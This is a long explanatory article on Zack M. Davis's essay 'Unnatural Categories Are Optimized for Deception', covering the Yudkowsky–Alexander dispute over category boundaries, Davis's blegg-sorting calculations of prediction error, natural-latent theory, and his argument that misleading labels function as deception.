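# Zack M. Davis's "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"

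## Can a category be wrong? The dispute behind the essay

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* is an essay in the philosophy of language by Zack M. Davis, a programmer and blogger. Davis published it on 8 January 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. He holds that categories exist to help people predict things, and that drawing their boundaries for some other purpose makes the predictions worse. When someone prefers the worse category anyway, he argues, the benefit usually comes from misleading someone, possibly themselves.

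Davis uses "category" to mean a label together with the expectations it creates. When a sailor calls out "dolphin", a companion who has not yet seen the animal begins to expect fins, a tail and a certain size. Whether a category in this sense can be mistaken was already a contentious question on LessWrong, because the two writers its members read most, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, appeared to have given opposite answers.

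### Words as labels for clusters

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays shaped the forum's vocabulary, gave his answer in 2008 in a series of posts called "A Human's Guide to Words". It builds on *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, which describes "thingspace", a space with a dimension for every measurable feature an object could have, such as mass, volume, colour and each base of its DNA. Every object is a single point in this space, and its position contains everything there is to know about it. Heavier robins are nearly always bigger, so robins fall almost on a line along the dimensions of mass and volume. When all birds are plotted by how similar people find them, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight groups near the centre, eagles and falcons sit close by, and penguins and ostriches lie farther out.

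A dense region of this kind is called a cluster. Clusters are useful because someone who knows a few features of an object in one can guess many of the others. A subspace of Thingspace includes only some of the objects' features, such as mass and volume but not colour. Objects that are close together in one subspace may be far apart in another.

In Yudkowsky's view, clusters of similar things exist before the words for them. People met birds, noticed that their features go together, and formed a concept that roughly covers the cluster. A definition only needs to lead the listener to the right cluster. "Feathered flying things" does this well enough for birds, even though penguins do not fly. Yudkowsky regards the penguin objection as nitpicking because a natural cluster may have no feature that all its members share and all outsiders lack.

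A definition can also fail to lead anywhere useful. In *Where to Draw the Boundary?*, Yudkowsky invents the word "electromugnetism", which covers lightning, compasses and Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" (now known as hypnosis) but leaves out light. Anyone who asks how electromugnetism works will look for a common cause that does not exist, and will lack one of the phenomena needed to discover electromagnetism. He makes the same point about dolphins, which people once counted as fish. Yudkowsky argues that a list of fish containing salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout is a guess about which things belong together, and that the guess can be wrong. He says that anyone who defends the list on the grounds that a list cannot be false should "stop playing nitwit games" and take the dolphins off.

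The dolphin example was not Yudkowsky's best. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Where to Draw the Boundary?*, reposted the essay for discussion, and David Gerard commented that "fish" is itself a poor grouping by descent, because it covers only part of a branch of the family tree. If ancestry is the test, the list has a problem even without the dolphins; otherwise, Yudkowsky should have explained what the test is. Davis accepts the general lesson but called the dismissal "sloppy and flawed" in his 2021 *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*.

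### Alexander's argument: foolish but never false

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, drew a different lesson from the same sea creatures in November 2014. *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* begins with atheists who fault the Bible for calling Jonah's whale a fish. Alexander imagines a time traveller who has learned that *dag* is Hebrew for fish and *behemah* for mammal, and who tells King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*. Solomon answers that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea and *behemah* are legged creatures that walk on land. The traveller brings up genes, then the tiny hairs on a whale's skin. Solomon does not care, because he has to decide whether to assign whale oil to his Ministry of Dag, which has ships and a coastal office, or to his Ministry of Behemah, whose people hunt inland on horseback.

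Alexander says Solomon could study genetics for ten years and still hold his position. The king could reply that a word for creatures related by descent would be handy, and that the traveller should coin one because *behemah* is taken. Alexander thinks that once everyone agrees on facts such as whether whales have fins or hairs or live in the ocean, there is no further fact about whether a whale is a fish.

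He then explains why such quarrels arise, borrowing directly from Yudkowsky. Planets tend to be large and round, to follow regular orbits and to have cleared their neighbourhood of debris. People connect all these features to one central idea, "planet", rather than keep track of how each feature bears on the others. This shortcut works until they meet Pluto, which has about half the features. The features don't settle whether Pluto is a planet, so somebody has to pick a tiebreaker by fiat. Astronomers did so at a meeting of the International Astronomical Union. Biologists made descent the tiebreaker for whales, and Solomon might reasonably have chosen habitat.

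The analogy with national borders carries the argument to its conclusion. Suppose the United Nations asks an official to draw the line between Israel and a Palestinian state. The official could hand Tel Aviv to Palestine, or make Palestine a perfect circle five miles in radius. Either choice would be absurd, because it would serve none of the aims that anyone has in drawing the border, but neither would be *false*. Alexander says the same of a category "fish" that takes in herring, dragonflies and asteroids. It is stupid, and it is not an error of fact. Real borders, he adds, often take odd shapes for reasons that have nothing to do with geography: Turkey kept a few square metres inside a Syrian village because an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks lay buried there. (Davis's reply, in brief, is that nobody uses a border to make predictions.)

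Many readers took Alexander to mean that people may define words however they like. He later added a note at the end of the essay to correct them (in December 2019, according to Davis). In it, he says that definitions have consequences, which can include confusion, muddled communication and openings for deceptive rhetoric. He adds that the territory, meaning the world that the words describe, usually suggests only a few plausible definitions, and that the problems get worse the further a definition is from these.

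Given that note, Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree much less. Both now hold that the world makes some boundaries better than others. The remaining question is what may outweigh a bad fit, and Alexander's own examples differ on this point. Solomon's *dag* resemble one another in shape, habitat and how people catch them, so his word follows a cluster in the subspace he cares about. The Turkish exclave follows no such resemblance and exists because Turkey wanted to honour a dead man. Davis makes this difference his central complaint in *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, a memoir from 2023. He grants that people with different interests will want to predict different features and so will need different categories, but he denies that this licenses moving a boundary to spare someone's feelings. By Davis's account, Alexander answered in correspondence that a little awkwardness in a category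 was acceptable if the benefit to people was large enough.

### The political setting

Alexander's essay answers an argument that people who care about truth must classify transgender people by their birth sex, even if kindness recommends otherwise. He replies that typical men share many features, such as chromosomes, anatomy, dress and self-identification, but some people have only some of them, so a tiebreaker is needed here too. He thinks most people name the Y chromosome, but would also classify someone with XY chromosomes as a woman if her body did not respond to male hormones and she looked female all her life. The transgender movement proposes self-identification as the tiebreaker, and in Alexander's view such a proposal can be neither true nor false. He had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to the hospital where he worked. He wrote that if a slightly strange category boundary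 could save a life, no "rule of rationality" forbade it and the rules of human decency favored it.

Davis has been open that this dispute led him to write. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context for My Philosophy of Language Agenda*, he explains that he thought many people were getting the philosophy of language wrong for political convenience. He maintains that sentences such as "trans women are women" need an argument on the empirical merits, and that a definition cannot make them true. He does not object to a second sense of "women" where it causes no confusion. "Water", for example, sometimes includes ice, and a speaker can clarify which sense he meant without giving offence. Davis complains that people around him would not permit the same clarification about "women".

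The other provocation was a Twitter thread that Yudkowsky posted on 28 November 2018, which Davis's memoir quotes at length. Davis writes there that he means to damage Yudkowsky's reputation, so his commentary on the thread is partisan. Yudkowsky argued that people who change their name, ask for a different pronoun or have surgery are not lying, and that anyone who calls these acts false assertions is "ontologically confused". He reasoned that using a pronoun is an act that makes no claim about chromosomes, and that nobody is tricked when everyone involved knows what the speaker means. He treated the question of how people *ought* to use words as a separate debate about policy. Davis thought this left out how words inform a listener. In his view, calling the person in a photograph a man summarises a guess about dozens of traits at once, and a rule that imposes another word obscures the guess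 even if nobody says anything false. After someone sent Yudkowsky an earlier essay of Davis's, Yudkowsky added to the thread that the essay's position was not ontologically confused. He clarified his own view in a Facebook post in September 2020.

Davis usually kept transgender people out of his LessWrong posts and wrote about invented objects, but some readers objected to that too. His parable "Blegg Mode", which the forum discussed in March 2019, is set in a factory that sorts two kinds of object from Yudkowsky's writing: bleggs, which are blue and egg-shaped, and rubes, which are red cubes. The sorter finds "adapted bleggs", which look like bleggs but nine times out of ten contain the metal typical of rubes. One commenter denied that this was depoliticised in any useful sense, noting that Orwell never mentions the Soviet Union in *Animal Farm* either, and said the parable's details seemed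 made to support one view of how to classify transgender people. The commenter also thought Davis had misread Alexander, and that Alexander knew some boundaries fit the world better than others but judged that several fitted about equally well in this case. A defender of Davis replied that prominent people had made a general claim about categories, and that the claim deserved correction whatever one believes about gender.

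### Davis's first reply

Davis made his general case in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, which he posted in April 2019 and later described as a "stealth reply" to Alexander and to Yudkowsky's thread. The plural in the title is deliberate, since Davis concedes that no word has a single correct boundary. He asks only that a boundary capture *some* statistical structure in the world, and there may be more than one.

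This lets him defend both the sailors' category and the biologists'. A person who has never seen a dolphin but is told that it lives in water will rightly expect fins and a streamlined body. But if the same person expects dolphins to lay eggs because 97 per cent of known fish species do, the guess will be wrong. Dolphins cluster with fish in one subspace and with mammals in another. In Davis's small numerical model of how this can happen, the point (1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2) is close to (1, 2, 2, 1) on its first two coordinates and to (8, 9, 9, 10) on its last two.

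A person's values may therefore decide which features to attend to, but not which clusters turn up once those features are chosen. Davis illustrates this with two maps. A cartographer may leave every mountain off a political map, because showing mountains isn't its purpose. But a cartographer who leaves Mount Everest off a map of mountains because his sister died climbing it has made a bad map.

Davis considers whether someone could redraw a category's boundary and still predict just as well. His example uses objects with three measurable features. One group, the Foos, clusters around (1, 2, 3), and another clusters around (2, 4, 6). Someone stretches "Foo" to cover both groups and says this will do no harm, because when he sees an object whose first feature is 2, he will call it a Foo and still expect the other two to be 4 and 6. Davis answers that this person isn't really using the new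 category. If the groups are equally large, the stretched category supports guesses of 3 and 4.5, the averages for the last two features. Someone who still expects 4 and 6 is using the old cluster without naming it. The example is better evidence about communication than about private thought, since the speaker may still predict just as well, while listeners who have only the word to go on will predict much worse.

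The essay's other calculation concerns a worker who asks for a promotion and receives the title "Vice President of Sorting", with the same tasks, the same wage and the same supervisor. Davis supposes that two thirds of all jobs are low in complexity, pay, authority and title, and that the remaining third are high in all four. A job-seeker who learns the title then knows the pay for certain. Now employers give grand titles to half of the low jobs. Davis measures the damage by mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

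I(pay; title) = H(pay) + H(title) − H(pay, title)

Here H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The mutual information is about 0.918 bits before the change and 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25, afterwards. A modest title still guarantees modest pay, but a grand one now comes with modest pay half the time. The employers may have meant well, and some workers will benefit from having the title on a résumé, but everyone who relied on titles to learn about jobs has lost most of the information those titles provided.

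A defender of the employers could accept every figure and still ask why it matters, if the workers like their titles. In 2019 Davis mostly responded by urging people to use words with the intent, above all, of reflecting the territory. When a commenter pressed him late in 2020, he conceded that the 2019 essay had relied on intuitions about what concepts ought to be. He explained that he meant a concept is "wrong" only in the sense that it yields worse probabilistic predictions than its rivals, which anyone can check by calculation in simple cases. He was already drafting the 2021 essay to fill the gaps in the first, including why anybody would want a concept that yields worse predictions.

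## Unnatural categories and how their cost is measured

In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Davis scores a category by how far off a listener's guesses will be. In 2019 he had measured the value of a job title in bits, but counting bits alone cannot show what is wrong with an unnatural category. Any label that rules out half of the possibilities provides one bit, however scattered the things it covers.

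Davis's first example is guessing a number drawn at random from 1 to 8. He scores a guess by its expected squared error, which is the square of the gap between the guess and the true number, averaged over all the possibilities. The best guess is the mean, 4.5, with an expected squared error of 5.25.

The guesser may now learn either whether the number is odd or even, or whether it falls in 1–4 or 5–8. Each answer cuts eight possibilities to four, so each carries one bit. If the guesser hears "even", the candidates are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the best guess is 5, and the squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9 average 5. "Odd" gives the same average. If the guesser hears "1–4", the best guess is 2.5 and the average falls to 1.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even therefore removes about 5 per cent of the original error, while learning its range removes about 76 per cent. The range is more informative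 here because the numbers in each group are close together, but that matters only to someone who cares how big the number is. Someone who wants to know whether that many people can be split into pairs needs to know whether the number is odd or even.

### The factory

Davis next imagines an engineer who must program a machine to sort bleggs from rubes. A camera system scores each object from 0 to 7 for blueness and from 0 to 7 for "eggness", and an expensive scanner detects vanadium. There are 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 possible combinations, so a full description of the objects is a table of 128 probabilities. The table is highly repetitive, since nearly all the objects score high on both scales or low on both, and only high scorers contain vanadium.

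A single hidden variable, the object's category, accounts for the pattern. In Davis's model 48 per cent of objects are bleggs, 48 per cent are rubes and 4 per cent are something else. Once the category is known, the features are independent of one another: if an object is certainly a blegg, its colour gives no further clue to its shape. The probability of any combination is then

P(blueness, eggness, vanadium) = Σ P(category) × P(blueness | category) × P(eggness | category) × P(vanadium | category)

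where the sum runs over the three categories. Statisticians call this a naive Bayes model. Davis gives its size as 57 parameters against 127 for the full table, which mixes two ways of counting. The 57 includes every entry in the smaller tables, while the 127 leaves out one entry because probabilities must add up to 1. Counted alike, the figures are 57 against 128, or 47 against 127. The saving grows quickly as the number of features rises.

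The category also lets the engineer infer features she hasn't observed. Suppose a black-and-white photograph shows an object with an eggness of 7. A quarter of bleggs score 7, no rubes do, and an eighth of the other objects do, so the object is a blegg with probability 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.005), or 96 per cent. She can then expect a blueness of 5, 6 or 7 with 97.5 per cent confidence, though the photograph has no colour. She can also pass this information on in the single word "blegg", and a drilling machine that never received the photograph can act on it, as long as the machine's own model of bleggs describes the same cluster.

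To score the labels, Davis uses ordinary straight-line distance, counting vanadium as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With no label at all, the expected squared error is 13.63. With the natural labels it falls to 1.38, and the arithmetic is short. Bleggs score 5, 6 or 7 on each scale, with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, which leaves an error of 0.5 per scale and 1 in total. Rubes are the mirror image, at 0, 1 and 2. The other objects may score anything, with an error of 5.25 per scale, or 10.5. Hence

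0.48 × 1 + 0.48 × 1 + 0.04 × 10.5 = 1.38

Davis then draws a squiggly boundary that extends the blegg region in a tail into the rubes' corner of the plot. The error with these labels is 4.12, three times the earlier figure. His code, published as *calculations for "Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception"*, lists the squares that the tail covers. They hold three sixteenths of the rubes, or 9 per cent of all objects. The best guess for an object labelled "blegg" is now an eggness of about 5.4 and a blueness of about 5.2, instead of 6 and 6. That guess is slightly wrong for the real bleggs and badly wrong for the rubes labelled "blegg", and the two groups together account for about 3.55 of the 4.12.

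The natural labels in this comparison follow the hidden category, which the camera cannot always detect, while the squiggly labels follow the camera's scores. The natural grouping does even better when the comparison is made fair by basing both sets of labels on the scores. A rule that calls everything scoring 5 to 7 on both scales a blegg, everything scoring 0 to 2 on both a rube, and the rest "other" has an error of about 1.24.

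### Why a category is not a border

Davis uses this model to answer Alexander's comparison of categories with national borders. On a plot of blueness against eggness, "blegg" looks like a territory with a border, but Davis argues that moving the border changes the predictive model that the plot depicts. If the engineer reprograms her system to send "blegg" for an object with an eggness of 2 and a blueness of 1, the drilling machine wears out its bits on a rube.

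When the United States bought Alaska, the purchase changed which government gives orders to the soldiers and police there. That change isn't comparable because "countries aren't Bayesian networks," as Davis writes. Nobody was using latitude to estimate which country a place belongs to and then using the country to estimate longitude.

Davis concedes part of Alexander's case. No category is strictly false, because a category works like a hypothesis, and evidence can never completely refute a hypothesis that started with some probability. It can only show that the hypothesis predicts worse than its rivals. So even if boundaries cannot be false, it doesn't follow that they can go anywhere without losing accuracy. But this doesn't establish that prediction is a category's only purpose, and Alexander could accept the 4.12 and still think the boundary worth drawing.

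### Where values come in

Davis's measure depends on which features someone counts and how heavily they weigh an error in each, and the data don't determine either choice. Someone who has no interest in colour, for example, can leave out blueness, which changes all the scores.

| What the listener knows | Error, all three features | Error, eggness and vanadium only |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 13.63 | 6.94 |
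| Natural labels | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Squiggly labels | 4.12 | 1.81 |

But once these choices are fixed, the distribution of objects determines which grouping scores best, as Davis had argued in 2019 with his two maps. His best example of a category that depends on values is poison. Cyanide and hemlock belong together because people want to know what will kill them, and a chemist who knew nothing about humans would have no reason to group them. A list of poisons for dogs would be different, since the theobromine in chocolate can kill a dog but is harmless to people in normal amounts. Poisons are scattered when plotted by chemical structure but form a tight group when plotted by their effect on human health. So an irregular outline doesn't show that a category is unnatural unless one knows which features the speaker is trying to predict.

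Cailin O'Connor's *Evolving Perceptual Categories* gives some game-theoretic support to this picture. In the games it studies, a sender observes the state of the world and signals to a receiver, who then acts. Both benefit more when the act suits the state better. There are more states than signals, so the sender has to group states. The best strategies divide the space of states into cells, each containing the states nearest to one of the receiver's acts. These cells are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a cell stays inside it, so they have no squiggles. Evolution in these models usually leads to such categories, though there are exceptions when there are few states.

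However, "near" in these games refers only to payoffs. Two states have no distance between them if the same acts succeed in both, however different they are physically. If one escape route saves a vervet monkey from both leopards and human hunters, a single category will do for both. Similarly, surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look the same colour to humans. O'Connor concludes that evolved categories need not match the structure of the world but often will, because similar situations tend to call for similar acts. For example, running is the right response to a leopard whether it is 20 or 21 feet away. On this account, Solomon's *dag* is a good category, since whales and herring both require ships. The result also assumes that sender and receiver want the same thing, which is not true in the cases Davis cares about most.

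### Is squared error the right measure?

A reader of Davis's essay objected that squared error gives a speaker no reason to convey how uncertain a description is. A maker of precision electronics, for example, needs to know that a bar holds between 0.999 and 1.001 kg of gold, with a gram of impurities, and not just that it is "1 kg of pure gold". A score based on log probability would reward the fuller report. It grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened, so both false confidence and needless vagueness lower his score. The two scores agree for bell-shaped distributions of a fixed width, but otherwise they can differ.

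How much worse unnatural categories look depends on the scoring rule. Under log probability, "even" and "1–4" are equally good because each carries one bit about the exact number, so the contrast in Davis's opening example disappears. It nearly disappears in the factory example too, where the natural labels carry 1.16 bits about the exact combination of blueness, eggness and vanadium, and the squiggly ones carry 1.11. Davis notes that a category's shape is irrelevant to someone who cares only about the exact answer, and that compact categories do better when a close guess has some value.

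But if the factory only wants to know whether an object contains vanadium, the natural labels supply almost exactly one bit and the squiggly ones about 0.61, and this measure doesn't rely on distance. The squiggly category is clearly worse under either score when the factory has a reason to ask the question. Davis came to a similar view in discussion after the essay appeared. He called squared error standard but "pretty ad hoc", and observed that the result in the 1-to-8 example depended entirely on which feature was chosen, since 2 resembles 12,342 more than it resembles 3 if the feature is whether a number is odd or even.

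### Dolphins, five months later

If the result depends on which features are chosen, disputes between people who choose different features should be hard to settle with Davis's mathematics. Such a dispute arose in June 2021, when Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, wrote on Twitter that it took "staggering" contortions to believe that dolphins aren't fish. He argued that ancestry cannot define the word "fish", because the last common ancestor of everything that is clearly a fish was also an ancestor of frogs, birds and humans. He concluded that the word should follow features that people notice, which would make it cover all creatures that swim, including dolphins.

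Davis answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* that ancestry matters because an animal's genes influence all its other traits, so relatives tend to be alike in many ways at once. Descent is therefore a convenient, clear-cut test for membership in a group that is useful mainly because of those similarities. He agreed that a short word for swimming creatures would be useful, and that "fish" could serve, as an older sense of the word already does. He objected only to abolishing the narrower sense that millions of people use.

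Soares replied that the thread was partly a joke and not a veiled comment on gender, that he did not wholeheartedly believe its argument, and that he largely agreed with Davis. He still endorsed a warning that people who offer to refine your concepts are sometimes there to steal them. Davis was struck that Yudkowsky had retweeted the thread after calling the same view a nitwit game in 2008, and offered up to $2,000 for a public account of what had changed. Soares said that he had noticed and rejected a background assumption that descent is the one true way to classify living things. He had also found a use for the old concept, as when a child points at a sea creature and calls it a fish. He still thought it was a mistake to defend a boundary once it was known to be awkward, but he saw nothing wrong with explaining that one's concept was meant to predict something else.

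By then the two men agreed on almost everything the mathematics covers, and you can't calculate which of the two clusters containing dolphins the word should refer to.

In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, a follow-up from September 2021, Davis nevertheless argues that descent is the better basis for classification. Knowing that an animal is a finned swimmer lets us infer little else about it, he says, while knowing that it is a dolphin or a mammal lets us predict things that nobody had in mind when coining those words. He could not find out how many bones a dolphin has, for instance, but was confident that nearly all members of a species have the same number. Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish more than two thousand years before Darwin, which suggests that a careful observer could see the differences. Davis concedes that someone who only watches nature documentaries may never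 need these distinctions. His argument is strongest for a language shared with vets and zoologists, and it supports keeping the narrow sense of "fish" but gives no reason to drop the broad one.

### Where do the features come from?

The follow-up also reflects AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's criticism of the original essay. Wentworth objected that thingspace has no ready-made axes. He argued that a mind receives something more like a stream of pixels, and that most of the problem is working out which features to extract. He proposed defining a cluster by independence instead of distance. Under this definition, things form a cluster if, once a certain summary is known, each member carries no further information about the others. For example, someone who knows everything that trees have in common learns nothing more about one tree by examining another. Wentworth also suspected that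 such summaries are discrete, so that a natural concept has no near neighbours. This would explain how people can mean the same thing by a word after only a few examples.

Davis accepted much of this. He agreed that he had the real challenge backwards when he talked of choosing a subspace first, and wondered whether the measure of distance was a side issue, like the choice of base for a logarithm. He still wanted to know where the features come from, and asked whether one looks for whatever transformations of the pixels reveal such independence. "Roughly speaking, yes," Wentworth answered. In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis calls independence a deeper explanation than clusters, though an incomplete one, because somebody still has to find the variables. He had already used a version of it in his factory example, where the features of a blegg are independent once its category is known.

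The question matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because people state their intentions in human concepts. Davis's essay borrows an example of what could go wrong, in which an image classifier groups tiny molecular smiley faces with human smiles. Wentworth hopes that many concepts are natural abstractions, meaning that very different minds would form them because they summarise what distant parts of the world share.

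Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
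- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas comes close to meeting both conditions. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no further information about those in a distant one.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent has to account for everything the two parts share, which includes Alice's latent because each part reveals it. Conversely, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if hers can be recovered from each part, since Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. The result holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each. Knowing one batch leaves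 an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's median, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

This defines "natural" without a measure of distance, but the agents must still agree on how to divide the world into parts, and some pairs of parts have no natural latent. The agents must also agree closely in their predictions, because two agents' predictions can differ little by a standard measure while their natural latents differ enormously. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, Wentworth and Lorell point to the recognisable human concepts that researchers find inside neural networks, and to similarities between separately trained networks. A sceptic can answer that these networks all learned from human photographs, text and code, which would make them alike even if an alien mind had different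 concepts.

The theory also had a setback, which has since been repaired. The redundancy condition is strict, and many plausible latents satisfy only a looser, "stochastic" version. Suppose that temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. After you look at the mirror, you may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it exactly. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which argued that whenever a loose latent exists, a strict one does too, such as whether the temperature is low enough to fog the mirror. The forum version of *Natural Latents* first cited that proof to justify using the strict condition without losing generality, but later carried a correction because the proof had a fatal flaw. The translation theorem did not depend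 on it.

Lorell posted a new proof in August 2026, produced with the help of language models and verified by the proof checker Lean. It shows that the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the loose one. A bound that large is of little practical use, since a loose latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee only a strict latent with a total error of at most about 18 bits. Other contributors soon lowered the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest the true value is near 2.

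## From worse predictions to deception

In his title, Davis claims more than that unnatural categories predict badly. He claims that people choose them in order to deceive. The argument has four steps:

1. A label works by changing what a listener predicts.
2. Once the listener has settled which features matter, an unnatural label leaves her with worse predictions of those features than a natural one would.
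3. Someone who prefers the unnatural label anyway must want something other than accurate predictions.
4. The likeliest thing to want is the effect of the inaccurate predictions, which may lead other people to act in the speaker's favour or make the speaker feel better.

The factory calculations support the claim about worse predictions, and it follows easily that anyone who prefers the worse label has some other aim. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last step, that this aim is deception, and no calculation can prove a claim about motives. Davis words this step with some care, writing that agents who systematically depart from efficient labels are "better modeled" as trying to deceive each other or themselves. He also recognises at least one innocent motive, the need to coordinate.

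In an example from *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, one person declines to call a pill "poison" based on what it would do to a human who swallowed it. Another declines because the manufacturer might sue. A listener learns nothing about the pill from the second person's choice of word, but that person only wants to avoid a lawsuit and may regret misleading anyone. The manufacturer gains from the customers' ignorance, so the person who benefits from a misleading label need not be the person who uses it.

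### Valuing a boundary for its own sake

A critic could accept all of Davis's figures and say that she simply likes the squiggly boundary, and that her utility function, the ranking of outcomes that guides her choices, gives it enough value to make up for the lost accuracy. Davis attributes this objection to an imagined opponent in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, and replies that one can explain any behaviour by saying that the agent values behaving that way. Such an explanation therefore doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

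Davis argues that utility functions are informative because they restrict what a consistent agent can do. He illustrates this with a game based on the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambling. A switch starts in the Off position, and at midnight someone flips a coin. If it lands tails, the game ends. If it lands heads, an AI receives $100 with the switch Off, or $110 with the switch On unless a die comes up 6. If the AI pays a dollar before midnight to turn the switch On, then pays another dollar after the coin lands heads to turn it Off, it has spent two dollars and the switch is back in its original position.

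No utility function for money allows both choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that

(5/12) × u($110) > (1/2) × u($100)

and the second that

(5/6) × u($110) < u($100).

Doubling both sides of the first line contradicts the second. The AI may be working as its designers intended, but it isn't consistently pursuing money. It might have a bias towards certainty, or it might just like switches to be Off after midnight. Davis would find out by changing the situation and watching what the AI does. If it likes switches Off, it will turn them off even when nobody is gambling.

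Davis applies the same test to labels. The natural blegg label solves the problem of passing information between machines, and he asks what problem the squiggly label could solve. His question doesn't prove that nobody ever values a boundary for itself, but it suggests a way to check such a claim. An engineer who valued the squiggly boundary for itself would keep it after it stopped bringing her any other advantage.

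### The engineer with a second income

Davis's own answer is that the engineer owns a stake in the factory's supplier. The factory pays the supplier $2 for each blegg, $1 for each rube and nothing for objects in the "other" category. It counts them by the messages her classifier sends, not by the metal the factory recovers. With natural labels, the classifier sends BLEGG for 48 per cent of objects, and the supplier receives an average of 144 cents per object. With squiggly labels, the share rises to 58.1 per cent and the average payment to 155.69 cents.

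He then scores each set of labels by its expected squared error minus the payment in cents, so a lower score is better for the engineer. Davis reports the scores in the first two rows of the table below. He did not calculate the last two rows, which are derived from his published code.

| Labels | Squared error | Payment per object (cents) | Error minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.38 | 144.00 | −142.62 |
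| Squiggly | 4.12 | 155.69 | −151.57 |
| Always BLEGG | 13.63 | 200.00 | −186.37 |
| Natural, but "other" objects called BLEGG | 1.88 | 152.00 | −150.12 |

The squiggly labels beat the natural ones, as Davis says, but sending BLEGG every time beats both by a wide margin. The squiggly labels never come first among these three schemes, however much a cent counts against a unit of error. If a cent is worth less than about 0.22 units, the natural labels win, and if it is worth more, constant BLEGG wins.

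The engineer doesn't send BLEGG every time because someone would notice and fire her. Davis mentions this in the story but leaves it out of the score. The omission matters because the fear of being caught is what makes a modest tail on the boundary attractive. This fear also makes a stronger case for deception than the score does, since an engineer who cheats only as much as she can hide is relying on the factory's ignorance. However, the evidence of deception here is her secrecy, and another engineer might draw the same boundary openly.

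Davis also describes a continuum of scores, from one that counts only error to one that counts only revenue. When only revenue counts, the engineer always sends BLEGG and reveals nothing about the objects, which he calls deception pure and simple. He concludes that the scores in between reward partial deception. The last row of the table supports this conclusion better than his own example does. An engineer who passes off the odd objects, but not the rubes, as bleggs gains 8 cents per object and adds half a unit of error. Her scheme scores best of the four when a cent is worth between about 0.06 and 0.24 units of error.

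The imagined opponent says that Davis has conceded the point, since the squiggly category serves the engineer's goals and so no rule of rationality forbids it. Davis agrees, but only in the sense that no rule of rationality forbids lying. He thinks deception can be a sensible way to get what one wants, and asks only that people notice when they are deceiving.

### The gold and silver receipts

To show that redefining a word can amount to lying, Davis imagines a seller who delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars to a buyer who can't examine them until later. In one version, the seller writes a receipt for 60 gold bars and 20 silver bars, but lying is so common where they live that the buyer correctly expects a third of the bars listed as gold to be silver. In the other, the seller defines "gold bars" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows this. The seller writes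 the same receipt, which is true by his definition.

The metal, the receipt and the buyer's expectations are the same in both versions. Davis concludes that there is "no functional difference" between reserving the right to lie about a certain share of things and adopting a category that misclassifies the same share.

Two commenters disagreed. One asked how a definition can deceive anyone if the speaker is open about it, since the listener can still work out the correct probabilities, even if she might have preferred a more informative word. The other compared two ways of stretching the word "book". If someone announces that it now also covers vegan chocolate bars, his listeners are a little less certain whether to read or eat what he gives them. If he announces that it covers books and "a small number of random other things", they have much less idea what to expect, and he can change what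 those other things are whenever he likes.

The commenters can use the serial numbers to show a concrete advantage of redefining "gold" over lying. Suppose that half of the gold bars have odd numbers too, and that the receipt lists every bar by its number. Under the new definition, an even-numbered bar listed as gold must be gold. The buyer can be sure of the 40 even-numbered bars, while the label gives no information about the 40 with odd numbers. If the seller instead lies at random, the numbers don't help, and she can be sure only of the 20 bars listed as silver. Each label gives her an average of 0.5 bits of information in the first case and 0.31 in the second. Davis's equivalence therefore holds only when the listener cannot observe the feature that the new definition depends on.

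Davis answered the point about openness in July 2025. He agreed that whether a label counts as a lie depends on what people take it to mean. But if a misleading category stops being deceptive once the listener knows about it, he asked, does a lie also stop being deceptive once the listener knows how often the speaker lies? He referred the commenter to two other essays where he had worked on that problem.

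### Deception without intent

Davis had already dropped the usual requirement that a deceiver intend to deceive. In *Algorithms of Deception!*, from 2019, he imagines a reporter who tells a listener about random numbers he observes. Half of the numbers are 1s and only a sixteenth are 4s, but the reporter calls both "oneorfour". The listener divides these reports evenly between the two numbers and concludes that 4 comes up about 28 per cent of the time. When her plans fail, she accuses him of lying. He sincerely answers that everything he called a oneorfour was a oneorfour.

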